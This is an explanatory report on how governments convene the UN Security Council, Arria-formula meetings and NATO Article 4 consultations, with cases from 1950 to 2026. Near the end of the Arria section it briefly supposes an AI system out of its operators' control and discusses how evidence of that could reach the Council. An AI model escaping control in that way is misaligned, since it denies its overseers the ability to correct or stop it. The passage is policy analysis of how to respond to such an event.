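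Rau had received the American text at about 11.30 that morning and telegraphed it to New Delhi, where it could hardly have arrived before 1 a.m. local time. According to the UN Security Council's *474th Meeting* (1950), he then telephoned repeatedly, but the calls did not go through. The Council suspended its meeting from 5.10 p.m. until 10.25 p.m. so that both men could hear from their governments. Neither did, and the resolution passed seven to one without their votes.

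President Harry Truman had already made the most important decision, to provide American military support, and announced it at noon, three hours before the Council met. The UN commission in Korea had warned that the critical fighting might be over "in matter of days", so that a ceasefire would "prove academic". Confirmation that Seoul had fallen came the next day.

A draft resolution now reaches New Delhi in seconds, but a government that is unsure of the facts may take as long to decide how to vote as it did in 1950. *The Ambassador in India (Henderson) to the Secretary of State* (Henderson, 1950) reports that, on the first night of the Korean crisis, an Indian official told the American ambassador that his government could not issue substantive instructions until it knew more about what was happening. India nevertheless voted for the first resolution. Two days later, with military action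 at stake, India's delegate, Rau, would not vote without instructions. Better telephones would have helped him get them sooner.

The time to a meeting varies much less in real emergencies. The Council met eleven hours after the American request in 1950 and on the evening Russia recognised the breakaway regions in 2022. It met three days after Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace on 19 September 2025, the UN reported. The long wait over North Korea in 2014 followed a request not marked as urgent. The four days between the American letter and the meeting of January 2022 included a weekend, and the invasion was still weeks away.

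A new right to a faster meeting would therefore save a day or two at most. Governments could probably save more time by agreeing in advance who can instruct their representatives at night, and by arriving with a draft that others have already seen. Neither step would stop a permanent member from vetoing a resolution. In 2022 Russia vetoed the Council's draft less than two days after invading Ukraine, and it took nearly five more days for the General Assembly to adopt a non-binding demand that Russia withdraw.

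## Arria-formula meetings and outside experts at the Security Council

Only governments and the Secretary-General can use the rights described so far. An aid worker or an engineer may know more about a crisis than anyone on the Security Council, but has no right to speak there or to ask it to meet. The Arria formula, named after the Venezuelan ambassador who devised it in 1992, is an informal way for Council members to hear from such people.

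### A priest in the delegates' lounge

In March 1992, as Yugoslavia was breaking up, a Croat priest from Bosnia named Jozo Zovko contacted Diego Arria, then President of the Council. Zovko wanted to tell the Council's members about violence he had witnessed in Bosnia. Arria could not find a formal way to arrange this, so he invited the members to meet Zovko in the delegates' lounge at UN headquarters, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* (2020).

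Custom probably prevented a formal audience with the Council. According to Global Policy Forum (2003), an organisation that monitored the UN, long-standing practice allowed only delegations, senior government officials and UN officials to speak at the Council's regular meetings and consultations. Security Council Report, in a later account, writes that the rules of procedure made a formal audience impossible, but that is probably too strong. Rule 39 lets the Council invite UN staff or "other persons" whom it considers competent to supply information, and a priest with first-hand knowledge could have qualified.

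Some members had misgivings about Arria's idea, but members held seven such meetings in 1993. The meetings soon moved from the lounge to a basement conference room with interpreters.

### What one member can arrange alone

An Arria-formula meeting is an informal gathering of Council members at which outsiders can speak. Any member can call one, alone or with others, without anyone else's consent. The member that calls it chooses the subject and the speakers, and chairs the discussion. The only conditions are that at least one convener is a Council member and that the subject falls within the Council's responsibilities. Since 2017, states outside the Council have sometimes joined as co-organisers.

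Past speakers at Arria-formula meetings include visiting presidents, UN human rights investigators, campaigners and representatives of territories that most governments do not recognise as states. Council members do not have to attend. UN staff wrote in a 2002 background note, which the members adopted as a guideline in 2006, that the meetings "do not constitute an activity of the Council". As Sievers and Daws (2015) point out in *No quorum necessary for “Arria-formula” meetings*, this means there is no minimum attendance. When Lithuania held a meeting on human rights in Ukraine in March 2015, Angola, China, Russia and Venezuela stayed away, which was the largest number of absences up to then.

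An Arria meeting cannot adopt a decision, and the UN usually keeps no official record of it. But the convener can describe what the speakers said in a letter to the Council's President and ask the UN to circulate it as a Council document. The letter is useful to someone with evidence of a threat because members who stayed away could not easily claim later that they had not been told.

A formal briefing under Rule 39 carries more weight. It goes into the official record, and the Council can vote on a resolution at the same meeting. But the Council has to agree to the speaker, and if a member objects, the members decide by a procedural vote. Speakers may come from business, according to *Women civil society at the UN Security Council (January-April 2026)* by NGOWG, a coalition that tracks how often the Council hears from women in civil society. The Security Council's *Maintenance of international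 peace and security* (2023) records, for example, that the President invited Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, under this rule in July 2023.

Outsiders now speak at formal meetings much more often than in 1992. NGOWG counted nine women from civil society who briefed the Council in 2016 and 40 in 2019. Its *Women civil society at the UN Security Council (September–December 2025)* reports 31 for 2025, the lowest number since the first year of the pandemic. Some speakers may have trouble reaching New York, because by January 2026 the United States had fully suspended entry for nationals of certain countries. The Council's guidelines encourage members to let Arria speakers take part by video.

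### How often members use it

Council members held about eight Arria meetings a year in the 1990s, with a peak of 20 in 1996. According to Security Council Report's figures, they then nearly abandoned the format before using it more than ever.

| Year | Arria meetings |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 2 |
| 2011 | 1 |
| 2012 | 10 |
| 2013 | 6 |
| 2014 | 6 |
| 2015 | 17 |
| 2016 | 12 |
| 2017 | 17 |
| 2018 | 21 |
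| 2019 | 22 |
| 2020 | 22 |

By April 2021 the total number of Arria-formula meetings had reached 320, although an exact count may be impossible because few records of the early meetings exist. Council members appear to have used the format less since then. Slovenia took part in 27 Arria meetings during its two years on the Council, 2024 and 2025. If it attended nearly all of them, there were about fourteen a year. Slovenia also attended 558 formal meetings in those two years, so Arria meetings are a small part of ambassadors' work.

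### From an informal meeting to a resolution, and to nothing

On 3 December 2018 Poland, then an elected member, organised an Arria meeting on people with disabilities in armed conflict. Security Council Report calls it the first step towards resolution 2475 on the same subject, which the Council adopted on 20 June 2019. The subject suited the format because the resolution did not require members to take sides in a war. Poland also stayed on the Council long enough to work on the resolution until it was adopted.

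The Council acted faster on some other subjects, adopting a resolution on terrorist financing eight weeks after an Arria meeting in January 2019. But governments that organise such meetings often already have a resolution or formal debate in mind, so the meeting may be a step in their plan more than a cause of the result. The case of Darfur, the region of western Sudan where mass killing was under way in 2004, is better evidence that an Arria meeting can change what the Council deals with. Security Council Report credits a meeting on 24 May of that year with helping to bring the conflict before the Council.

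The meeting on Syria of 19 March 2018 shows how little a hearing may achieve. A Council vote on hearing Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, the UN's human rights chief, failed that day, so France and several other members immediately called an Arria meeting and moved to a conference room. *A New Low for Security Council* (Global Issues, 2018) reports that all fifteen members came and that some complained about the short notice. *Briefing to the Security Council under Arria formula* (Al Hussein, 2018) records Zeid telling them that the war showed "absolute disregard for even the most minimal standards of principle and law".

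In an interview on his own website, *How Arria-Formula Meetings Got Their Name*, Arria called the episode a success. He said the informal meeting was open to the media and got more coverage than a regular one would have. But Zeid wanted the Council to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes. That would have required a resolution. Members cannot adopt one at an Arria meeting, and Russia, which had opposed even hearing Zeid, could have vetoed one at a formal meeting.

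### Propaganda, walkouts and blocked webcasts

Arria meetings were private until 2012, with a few exceptions. Within a few years, most were open to every UN member. The first meeting to be broadcast, in August 2016, was about the Syrian city of Aleppo. The UN then began showing the meetings online, and it webcast 16 of the 21 held in 2018.

Sievers and Daws (2019), in *After several years of drift*, doubt that this was an improvement. Witnesses from war zones may put themselves and their families at risk by speaking in public, so they probably tell the members less than they would in private. In 2019, after a woman from a non-governmental organisation spoke at a formal meeting, Libya's representative wrote to the Council's President to criticise her. Seven members replied that they trusted she could carry on her work "unhindered". Diplomats are also less candid with an audience, and many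 now read prepared statements.

A public meeting with a UN backdrop appeals to governments that want to promote their own version of events. Security Council Report judged that at least six of the 22 Arria meetings in 2019, and at least ten of the 22 in 2020, were on subjects likely to divide the Council. Russia, which had organised only a few in the 1990s, organised nine between the start of 2020 and April 2021, mostly on Syria and Ukraine's Crimean peninsula. Estonia's ambassador spoke of "a proliferation" of these meetings in PassBlue's *Does the UN Security Council Have an Arria Formula Problem?* (2021). Arria told PassBlue that members had no other way to raise many issues, because China, Russia and the United States were holding the Council "hostage". India, which has its own objections, had stayed away from all but two Arria meetings since 2003, when Pakistan tried to arrange one with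 dissidents from Kashmir, a region both countries claim.

In 2023 the argument turned to webcasting. On 17 March, Albania and the United States held a meeting on human rights in North Korea. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Arria-formula Meeting on the Human Rights Situation* (2023) lists two North Korean refugees among the announced speakers. China blocked the UN from webcasting the meeting. The Jerusalem Post reported that journalists could still attend, and that a Chinese diplomat called the meeting "irresponsible" and the broadcast a waste of UN resources.

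Less than three weeks later, Russia held a meeting on taking children out of the war zone in Ukraine. The speakers included Maria Lvova-Belova, Russia's commissioner for children's rights, for whom the ICC had issued an arrest warrant in March over an alleged war crime. American and British diplomats walked out on her in protest, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain walk out at UN on Russian wanted for war crimes*. Their governments also blocked the UN webcast. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said the United States did not generally oppose webcasts but would not give Lvova-Belova "an international podium to spread disinformation", according to the UN (2023). A Russian diplomat then announced that Russia would block the webcasts of all similar meetings, citing what he called the "UK censorship clause". By June Russia had reportedly objected even to webcasting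 a Maltese meeting on women and counter-terrorism.

News reports at the time said that all fifteen members must agree to a webcast. Sievers and Daws (2023), in *What determines whether or not an Arria-formula meeting will be webcast?*, find no basis for this. Since the meetings are not a Council activity, an objection only expresses disapproval, and a convener who gives way does so voluntarily. Some conveners may not know this. Others may want to avoid a quarrel, or to keep the option of objecting when their opponents hold a meeting. Conveners also lose little by giving way, because they can stream the meeting on YouTube instead.

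A written rule on webcasts would end these disputes, and rules on speakers could keep people wanted for war crimes off the UN's channels. But any rule that gives other members a say over who speaks would turn the Arria meeting into something like a Rule 39 briefing, which members can already block. The Syrian meeting of 2018 could hardly have taken place under such a rule. The case against restricting speakers is therefore stronger, even though the lack of restrictions leaves the format open to propaganda. The Council's working group on procedure has tried and failed several times to agree on new guidelines.

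Any convener can protect witnesses by closing an Arria meeting, which requires no new rule. Thompson (2025), in *Statement by Shamala Kandiah Thompson*, urged the Council to use closed Arria meetings more often because civil society speakers may be more frank in them. Governments looking for publicity, however, will not want to close their meetings. In July 2026 Russia announced an Arria meeting on the "crimes of the Kyiv regime", according to Govorit Moskva's *Постпредство России анонсировало неформальное заседание Совбеза ООН по Украине*. In October Russia complained that a senior UN official had gone to another event instead of an informal meeting on Ukraine, according to RIA Novosti's *Небензя раскритиковал помощника генсека ООН за пропуск заседания по Украине* (2026).

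### Arria meetings on AI

Council members have used the Arria formula for AI at least twice. On 19 December 2023, Albania and the United Arab Emirates held a meeting on how AI affects hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An earlier meeting, in May 2021, covered emerging technologies in general.

Greece, France and South Korea convened the broadest of these meetings on 4 April 2025, with Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands as co-sponsors. They booked a conference room for three hours, according to their concept note, *Harnessing safe, inclusive, trustworthy AI* (2025). They wanted to discuss practical UN responses, including ways to keep military AI from reaching the wrong hands. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists three expected speakers: Giannis Mastrogeorgiou, who coordinates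 Greece's advisory committee on AI; Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research; and Charlotte Scaddan, a UN adviser on information. States outside the Council could also speak, and Mohamed Abushahab did so for the United Arab Emirates, whose Council term had ended.

All three speakers worked for a government or the UN, and none came from a company building the most capable models. The organisers had planned a general discussion, so the meeting is weak evidence of how the format would work in an emergency. Company heads later spoke at a formal Council meeting in September 2026, where Sam Altman of OpenAI called for rapid reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). But such invitations are occasional, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published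 that month, found that the Council still has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks.

### Getting urgent evidence heard

A scientist or company with evidence that an AI system was out of its operators' control would first have to persuade at least one of the Council's fifteen members to act. An American or Chinese company could go to its own government, which has a permanent seat, but that government might prefer to handle the matter alone. Greece and France would be natural alternatives in December 2026, since both convened the 2025 meeting, though Greece leaves the Council at the end of that month. A company that went to a foreign government would risk angering its own and might break secrecy laws.

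The member could then ask for a formal meeting under Rule 2 and propose the scientist as a speaker under Rule 39, while keeping a conference room ready for an Arria-formula meeting in case fewer than nine members agreed. France and its partners switched to an Arria-formula meeting in 2018 without any such preparation.

The scientist would also need to decide how much to make public. A closed meeting is safer if the evidence could help someone copy a dangerous system, while an open one puts more pressure on governments that would rather wait. The scientist could show the details in private and give the convener a short statement to circulate as a Council document.

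Convincing the ambassadors may be harder than reaching them. Zovko described violence that diplomats could understand and compare with other reports, but few could judge the internal records of an AI system. They would probably ask experts in their own capitals, which could take days. A company might also have commercial reasons to exaggerate or play down what it had found. Security Council Report (2026) recommends a working group that includes members from outside government to help analyse and share information about technological threats. Until one exists, it would help if a second laboratory or a government's AI safety institute checked a scientist's evidence before the meeting.

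## NATO Article 4: Turkey's requests from 2003 to 2020, and Poland's in 2014

Article 4 of the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty gives each NATO member the right to call the allies to consult. No member formally invoked it until Turkey did in February 2003, more than fifty years later. Turkey made five of the six requests from then through 2020, and Poland made the other.

The allies probably neglected Article 4 because they seldom needed it. NATO made the North Atlantic Council permanent in 1952, so any member could raise a concern at an ordinary meeting. NATO's list of invocations does not include even the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt against American wishes. Because the allies already meet every week, a formal request mainly adds urgency and publicity.

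### How a request works

The treaty does not say how a member must make the request. Turkey wrote a letter in 2003, and in 2020 its foreign minister asked during a phone call with NATO's Secretary General, who chairs the Council. The Secretary General then announces a meeting. Every member keeps a permanent delegation at NATO headquarters in Brussels, so the ambassadors are nearby and often have some idea of each other's positions.

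The ambassador of the country that requested consultations usually describes what has happened and how its government is responding. The other allies are "encouraged to react", in NATO's phrase, and the Council issues a statement if all members agree on the wording. The matter then stays on NATO's agenda even if no further meeting is planned, according to *NATO demands halt to Syria aggression against Turkey*, an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in Hürriyet Daily News.

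The request dates below are from NATO's list.

| Request | Trigger | Time to a Council meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 10 February 2003 | Possible war in neighbouring Iraq | Same day; the Council was already meeting | Surveillance aircraft and missile defences, authorised after nine days |
| Turkey, 22 June 2012 | Syria shot down a Turkish jet | Four days | A statement condemning Syria |
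| Turkey, 3 October 2012 | Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians | Same night | A stronger statement; missile defences after a separate request |
| Poland, 3 March 2014 | Russia's actions in Ukraine | One day | Closer assessment of the crisis and a meeting with Russia |
| Turkey, 26 July 2015 | Terrorist attacks in Turkey | Two days | A statement of solidarity |
| Turkey, 28 February 2020 | An air strike killed Turkish soldiers in Syria | Less than a day after a late-night phone call | Solidarity, but no new military help |

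The delay in June 2012 may have been shorter than four days. NATO dates Turkey's request to Friday, the day Syria shot down the jet, but its *North Atlantic Council to meet following Turkey's request for Article 4 consultations* (2012) announced the meeting on Sunday, for the following Tuesday.

### How Article 4 relates to Article 5

Article 4 does not oblige allies to help one another, unlike Article 5, NATO's promise of collective defence. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all, and each must help by taking "such action as it deems necessary" (treaty text quoted in the Belfer Center's guide to Article 5). Each ally can choose what help to give, and it need not be military.

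Article 4 is easier to use than Article 5, which requires an armed attack. To invoke Article 4, a member needs only to believe that an ally is under threat. Article 4 also has no geographical limit. According to CEPA, a research institute in Washington, the treaty's drafters included the article partly with European colonies in mind, although no member ever used it for one.

A government can invoke Article 5 without first invoking Article 4, and consulting under Article 4 does not commit anyone to collective defence later. Choosing Article 4 can be a way to show restraint. In 2012 Syria shot down a Turkish aircraft and then killed people on Turkish soil. Turkey could have tried to present either event as an armed attack, but it asked for consultations instead. After the first meeting, Secretary General Anders Fogh Rasmussen told reporters, "We did not discuss Article 5" (NATO). A diplomat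 told AFP that nobody mentioned Article 5 at the second meeting either.

### February 2003: the fight over defending Turkey

In late 2002 the United States was preparing for a possible war against Iraq, which it suspected of having weapons of mass destruction. Turkey borders Iraq and was a likely base for an attack, so Iraq might have fired missiles at Turkey. In December the United States proposed six measures that NATO could take if war broke out, including help with Turkey's defence (NATO).

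France, Germany and Belgium refused to let military planning begin. They accepted that NATO had to defend Turkey, but UN inspectors were still trying to disarm Iraq peacefully, and they thought planning would signal that war was inevitable. The other sixteen allies thought it was a normal precaution to plan a member's defence, whatever the UN decided about Iraq.

On Thursday 6 February the Council discussed an American proposal to start the planning but could not agree. Secretary General Lord Robertson put the decision under a silence procedure, which gave members until Monday to object, according to NATO's *Consultations on measures to protect Turkey* (2003). All three objected on Monday morning.

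Turkey invoked Article 4 the same morning. RFE/RL (2003), an American-funded broadcaster, reported that Turkey feared NATO would not finish the planning in time. The Council was already holding its fifth emergency meeting on the subject. Like Guterres with his letter on Gaza, Turkey was using a convening right to put pressure on a body that was already meeting.

The ambassadors met again that afternoon to hear General Harald Kujat, chairman of NATO's Military Committee, describe the danger to Turkey. Robertson (2003), in *Statement to the Press*, called the threat real and said the allies disagreed only about when to start planning. Reuters (2003) reported that the American ambassador, Nicholas Burns, called Turkey's use of such a rarely invoked article "a special reason to act very quickly".

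The objectors promised to honour their obligations to Turkey but rejected any decision before 14 February, when the chief weapons inspectors were due to return to the Security Council (RFE/RL). On Tuesday evening the North Atlantic Council met for only twenty minutes. On Wednesday morning Robertson made a new proposal focused on Turkey's own defensive needs. Some countries rejected it, and they had not changed their position when the ambassadors discussed it again for 45 minutes that evening.

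The deadlock lasted until Sunday 16 February, when Robertson concluded that the Council could make no further progress. He took the matter to the Defence Planning Committee, which included every ally except France, because France had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. RFE/RL (2003) reported that the allies had used the same committee to get around French objections in 1991, when they sent forces to Turkey during the Gulf War. Belgium and Germany now gave way, and Robertson announced an agreement thirteen hours after the ambassadors began meeting that morning.

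The committee first asked for military advice on providing AWACS radar surveillance aircraft, missile defences, and protection against chemical and biological weapons. It authorised all three on 19 February (NATO), and the first equipment arrived the next day. Four AWACS aircraft and five batteries of Patriot air-defence missiles, three Dutch and two American, followed over the next few weeks. NATO committed more than 1,000 personnel, and the last of its forces left Turkey on 3 May, according to NATO (2003).

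### What Turkey gained by invoking Article 4

France, Germany and Belgium had to consult with Turkey and did not try to refuse, but they blocked agreement on help for six days. Any one of them could have done so alone, because the Council decides by consensus.

Turkey's request may still have made agreement easier. Before Turkey made it, the Council was considering an American proposal that looked like preparation for an American war. In its decision of 16 February (NATO, 2003), the committee described the planning as a consequence of Turkey's request, supported the UN's efforts to find a peaceful solution, and stated that the decision did not prejudge any other military operation. Belgium and Germany could accept those terms without seeming to endorse an invasion.

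However, the agreement also came two days after the inspectors appeared at the Security Council, so the objectors had got the delay they wanted. It also came only once France was no longer taking part. France's absence was probably the most important of these factors, since Turkey's request had been before the North Atlantic Council all week without a decision.

In *Consensus Decisionmaking in NATO*, Lindstrom (2003) asked whether the allies had violated the treaty by deciding without France, and whether France had violated it by refusing to help defend Turkey. Both charges look weak. The treaty does not require consensus, and according to NATO, every member, including France, agreed to move the matter to the committee. No one had attacked Turkey, so France had no duty to assist it under Article 5.

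The allies could not use this workaround today. France rejoined the integrated military structure in 2009, and NATO abolished the Defence Planning Committee in 2010. If one member blocks help now, the others can still offer their own forces without a NATO decision. In 2003 the Netherlands and the United States could have lent Turkey their Patriots that way, but the AWACS aircraft belonged to NATO, so sending them required one.

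### The two requests of 2012

Syria's civil war led to the next two requests. At the meeting on 26 June 2012, Turkey's ambassador briefed the allies on the loss of its jet, and they condemned Syria's action "in the strongest terms". Reporters asked Rasmussen how long the aircraft had been in Syrian airspace and whether the allies were satisfied with Turkey's explanation. He declined to discuss the details but said the allies had based their condemnation on the ambassador's briefing. Allies can agree on a statement quickly if they are willing to accept one member's account of the facts. They may be less willing when the evidence is hard to interpret or when the member has an obvious reason to slant it.

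On 3 October, shells from Syria hit the Turkish border town of Akçakale. Turkey fired back and asked for another meeting. The ambassadors had already held a regular meeting that day, and many had to return to headquarters late at night. They met for about forty minutes. In their statement (NATO, 2012), they called Syria's recent acts "a clear and present danger" to an ally and demanded an immediate end to them.

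Turkey also wrote to the UN Security Council, accusing Syria of an "act of aggression". Council members began discussing a draft press statement the same day but were still negotiating on 4 October, according to Security Council Report's *Syria Press Statement Negotiations Continue* (2012). A press statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members. NATO also needed all its members to agree, and it had almost twice as many, but none was an ally of Syria, as Russia was on the Security Council.

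Neither NATO meeting produced military help, which Turkey requested separately on 21 November, seven weeks after the shelling. In a statement republished in the Atlantic Council's *Turkey’s official statement on request for ‘Allied air defense elements’* (2012), the Turkish foreign ministry cited both sets of consultations as background to its request. NATO's foreign ministers also referred to both when they agreed on 4 December to strengthen Turkey's air defences (NATO (2012)). Turkey could have made this request without invoking Article 4, but by then the allies had twice declared publicly that they stood with it, which would have made a refusal awkward.

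Germany, the Netherlands and the United States each supplied two Patriot batteries. The first was ready for use on 26 January 2013 and the last on 15 February, twelve weeks after Turkey's request (NATO). In 2003, the Dutch Patriots had reached Turkey less than three weeks after it invoked Article 4, despite the quarrel. The allies had expected a war within weeks and had been discussing possible measures since the previous December. In 2012 they agreed easily, but they still had to inspect sites, choose locations and ship most of the equipment by sea.

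### Poland, March 2014

After Russian forces moved into Ukraine's Crimean peninsula in 2014, Poland became the second country to invoke Article 4. Accounts of the date differ. Bruxelles2's *NATO, EU and OSCE emergency meetings* (2014) reported that the Council would meet on Sunday 2 March at Poland's request, under Article 4. The Council did meet that day, according to NATO's *North Atlantic Council meets on Ukraine* (2014). But NATO lists Poland's request under 3 March, and its *Secretary General announces North Atlantic Council to meet following Poland's request* (2014) announced a meeting for 4 March. Poland may have pressed for the first meeting and then formally requested another. Either way, it did not need Article 4 to get the allies to discuss Crimea.

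In announcing the meeting, NATO described events in and around Ukraine as a threat to neighbouring allied countries. This was enough for Article 4, even though nobody had attacked Poland and Ukraine was not a NATO member.

The results were modest. In *Statement to the media*, Rasmussen (2014) said that the allies would intensify their assessment of what the crisis meant for their own security, keep consulting Ukraine, and meet Russia the next day in the NATO-Russia Council. He announced no new forces for Poland. Russia annexed Crimea two weeks later.

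Poland gained a formal discussion among governments without Russia present, which Ukraine could not get at the UN. The allies could settle a common position on Tuesday and put it to the Russians on Wednesday.

### Turkey in 2015 and 2020

Turkey requested consultations in July 2015 after terrorist attacks, including one in the town of Suruç. NATO's *Secretary General announces North Atlantic Council to meet following Turkey's request* (2015) says that Turkey wanted to discuss the situation and tell the allies how it was responding. Jens Stoltenberg, who had succeeded Rasmussen, said that all the allies supported the resulting statement of solidarity and that Turkey had not asked for more NATO forces (NATO). When a reporter asked about Turkey's plan for a buffer zone inside Syria, he answered that this was a matter for Turkey and the United States. A government can therefore use Article 4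 to gather political support without giving NATO control of its military plans.

In 2020 Turkey wanted more than verbal support. On 27 February an air strike killed at least 33 Turkish soldiers in Idlib, a province of north-western Syria where Russia was backing a Syrian government offensive. Turkey's foreign minister, Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu, asked Stoltenberg for consultations late that night, and the Council met the next day (NATO). Article 5 would have been hard to apply because the soldiers had died outside Turkey, but this did not prevent consultations under Article 4.

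Before the meeting, a spokesman for the Turkish presidency called for a no-fly zone over Idlib. The allies offered condolences and agreed to keep up their help with Turkey's air defences, but promised nothing new, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO offers Turkey solidarity but no pledges* (2020). A Turkish journalist told Stoltenberg that the allies were supplying only 40 per cent of the support measures meant for Turkey. Stoltenberg did not dispute the figure and said the allies were constantly looking at what more they could do.

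The allies could not agree on a joint statement, according to Greek Reporter, which cited the Greek newspaper Kathimerini. Greece wanted the statement to include a paragraph about refugees and migrants crossing from Turkey. The United States, Britain, France and Germany refused, so Greece blocked the text. Stoltenberg still told reporters that the allies had expressed "full solidarity with Turkey".

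## NATO Article 4 and Russia: the requests of 2022 and 2025, and the choice not to ask in 2026

No ally invoked Article 4 for almost two years after Turkey's request of February 2020. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eight allies invoked it together: Bulgaria, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. This was the first joint request, although any one of the eight could have obtained the same consultations alone.

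The North Atlantic Council met that day and activated the alliance's defence plans at the request of NATO's top military commander, General Tod Wolters. This allowed him to send forces where he thought the eastern members needed them. NATO's leaders met by video on 25 February, the day Russia vetoed the Security Council's draft resolution. They announced that parts of the NATO Response Force, a multinational force kept ready to move at short notice, would deploy for collective defence for the first time. A month later they agreed to set up new battlegroups in Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia.

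This request probably caused little of the military response that followed, though no other Article 4 request has preceded such a large one. The allies had watched Russian troops gather around Ukraine for months, the defence plans already existed, and the Council would surely have met that day anyway. The eight did put on record that they considered NATO members threatened, even though Ukraine was not a member. Poland had used the article the same way over Crimea in 2014.

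### Drones over Poland, 10 September 2025

The next request came three and a half years later. On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, Russian drones violated Polish airspace 19 times, according to the Polish government's *Poland Moves to Invoke NATO Article 4 After Airspace Violation* (2025). The military confirmed bringing down three, the last at 6.45 a.m. Drones had strayed into Poland from Ukraine before, but this time a significant number came from Belarus, which was about to hold a joint military exercise with its ally Russia near the Polish border.

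Prime Minister Donald Tusk and President Karol Nawrocki, from rival political camps, decided together to invoke Article 4. Tusk told parliament that there was no reason to claim Poland was at war, but that words of solidarity were "not enough". Invoking Article 4 let Poland show alarm without calling the incident an armed attack. An analyst pointed out in Newsday that the allies did not use Article 4 first the only time they invoked Article 5, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

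The consultations took place the same day, partly by luck. The request came on a Wednesday when the ambassadors had a regular meeting, and they held the consultations there, according to the Associated Press article *NATO allies held Article 4 consultations after Russian drone incursion* (2025).

The ambassadors met before NATO had finished assessing the incident. Secretary General Mark Rutte, who had succeeded Stoltenberg, said afterwards that it was not yet clear whether Russia had sent the drones into Poland on purpose, but he called its behaviour "reckless and dangerous", according to Belga's *Poland triggers NATO Article 4 as Rutte condemns Russia's "reckless" behaviour*. When a reporter asked whether NATO needed better defences against drones, he praised the Polish, Dutch, Italian and German forces for their work that night and said that the full assessment was still under way (NATO).

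Poland needed better air defence whether Russia had sent the drones into its airspace deliberately or they had strayed there, so the uncertainty about Russia's intentions did not delay a military response. On 12 September NATO launched Eastern Sentry to strengthen its defences along the whole eastern flank. Denmark, France and Germany were among the first to offer fighter jets, which can fly to a new base in hours, unlike the Patriot batteries Turkey requested in 2012.

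It is unclear how much the Article 4 request contributed to the launch of Eastern Sentry. Rutte later said that he and General Alexus Grynkewich, the alliance's top commander, had launched the operation, and that Grynkewich already had "the tools and authorities he needs" (NATO). If so, the operation depended mainly on powers that the allies had given their commander beforehand. The consultations probably helped by showing him and Rutte that no government would object.

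### Estonia, 19 to 23 September 2025

On Friday 19 September, three Russian MiG-31 fighter jets flew up to ten kilometres into Estonian airspace near Vaindloo, a small island in the Gulf of Finland. They stayed for about twelve minutes with their transponders off and without flight plans. Italian F-35s on NATO duty took off to intercept them, and Sweden and Finland also scrambled aircraft. Estonia asked for consultations under Article 4, the ninth use of the article and the second that month. It also took the matter to the UN Security Council. NATO and the Security Council discussed the incursion within two days of each other.

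After the Estonian incident, the Security Council met first, on Monday 22 September. The North Atlantic Council met on Tuesday morning, four days after the incident. NATO had moved first over the Polish drones, consulting the same day, while the Security Council met on 12 September. NATO had less reason to hurry over Estonia, since the jets had left long before its ambassadors could have met. The Security Council meeting on Estonia also took place as ministers were gathering in New York for the General Assembly's annual debate, and at least eleven foreign ministers spoke.

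Russia took part in only one of the two meetings, the one in the Security Council. Its representative said the jets had made a planned flight from Karelia, in north-western Russia, to the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, in line with international rules. He blamed the complaint on "Russophobic hysteria". Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, held up radar images and photographs of the aircraft. The UN reported that most speakers condemned Russia, but China, Algeria, Guyana, Pakistan, Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia called for dialogue and restraint. The American representative said Russia either was trying to escalate the conflict or lacked full control of its pilots and drone operators.

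The meeting ended without a decision, and Russia could have vetoed any resolution condemning it. But the meeting did two things for Estonia that NATO could not. It made Russia give its version of events in public, where other governments could compare it with the radar evidence, and it let Estonia make its case to countries outside the alliance.

At NATO, Grynkewich briefed the ambassadors, who did not have to answer a Russian denial. All 32 allies agreed on a statement that Russia bore "full responsibility" for actions that risked miscalculation and endangered lives (NATO). They promised to reinforce the alliance's defences, including against air attack, but announced no new operation. NATO's clearest advantage over the Security Council was its aircraft, which had intercepted the Russian jets on the Friday, before either body met.

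The agreed text also left open the most difficult question, which was when to shoot down intruding aircraft. At the Security Council, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, had told Russia not to "whine" if Poland shot down the next intruder and the wreckage fell on NATO territory. In Brussels the next day, Rutte said the allies would defend their people but would not "always immediately shoot down a plane". Breaking Defense (2025) described this as being at odds with Poland's position, although Rutte insisted that they agreed. The allies' statement reserved the right to respond "in the manner, timing, and domain of our choosing", which both Rutte and Sikorski could accept.

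### August and November 2026: meetings without Article 4

Russian incursions continued in 2026, but no ally had invoked Article 4 again by early December. On 30 July a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile came down at Tarnawa-Kolonia in Poland. The North Atlantic Council met on 12 August without an Article 4 request. According to NATO (2026), it discussed airspace violations in Poland and Romania and other recent drone incidents, and expressed "full solidarity" with the countries affected.

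The allies were blunter about Russia than they had been over Estonia. According to Grosswald's analysis of the meeting, *NATO Calls the Poland and Romania Airspace Violations Evidence of Russia's Increasing Tolerance for Risk*, NATO now described Russia's conduct as showing "increasing tolerance for risk". This description appeared in a news item about the discussion, which carries less weight than a formal statement by the Council, and the allies gave their military no new tasks. The lack of an Article 4 request may not be the reason, since the formal consultations over Estonia had not produced a new operation either.

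On 20 November, more missiles fell on Poland. The first reports, such as PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026), described two Russian missiles and a suspected drone. By 1 December the count was three Kh-101 missiles, which Polish prosecutors traced to a factory in Dubna, Russia, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026). They had landed in south-east Poland, about 35 kilometres from where European troops were training for a possible post-war mission in Ukraine. Tusk called the incident a probable provocation, and the Kremlin denied responsibility.

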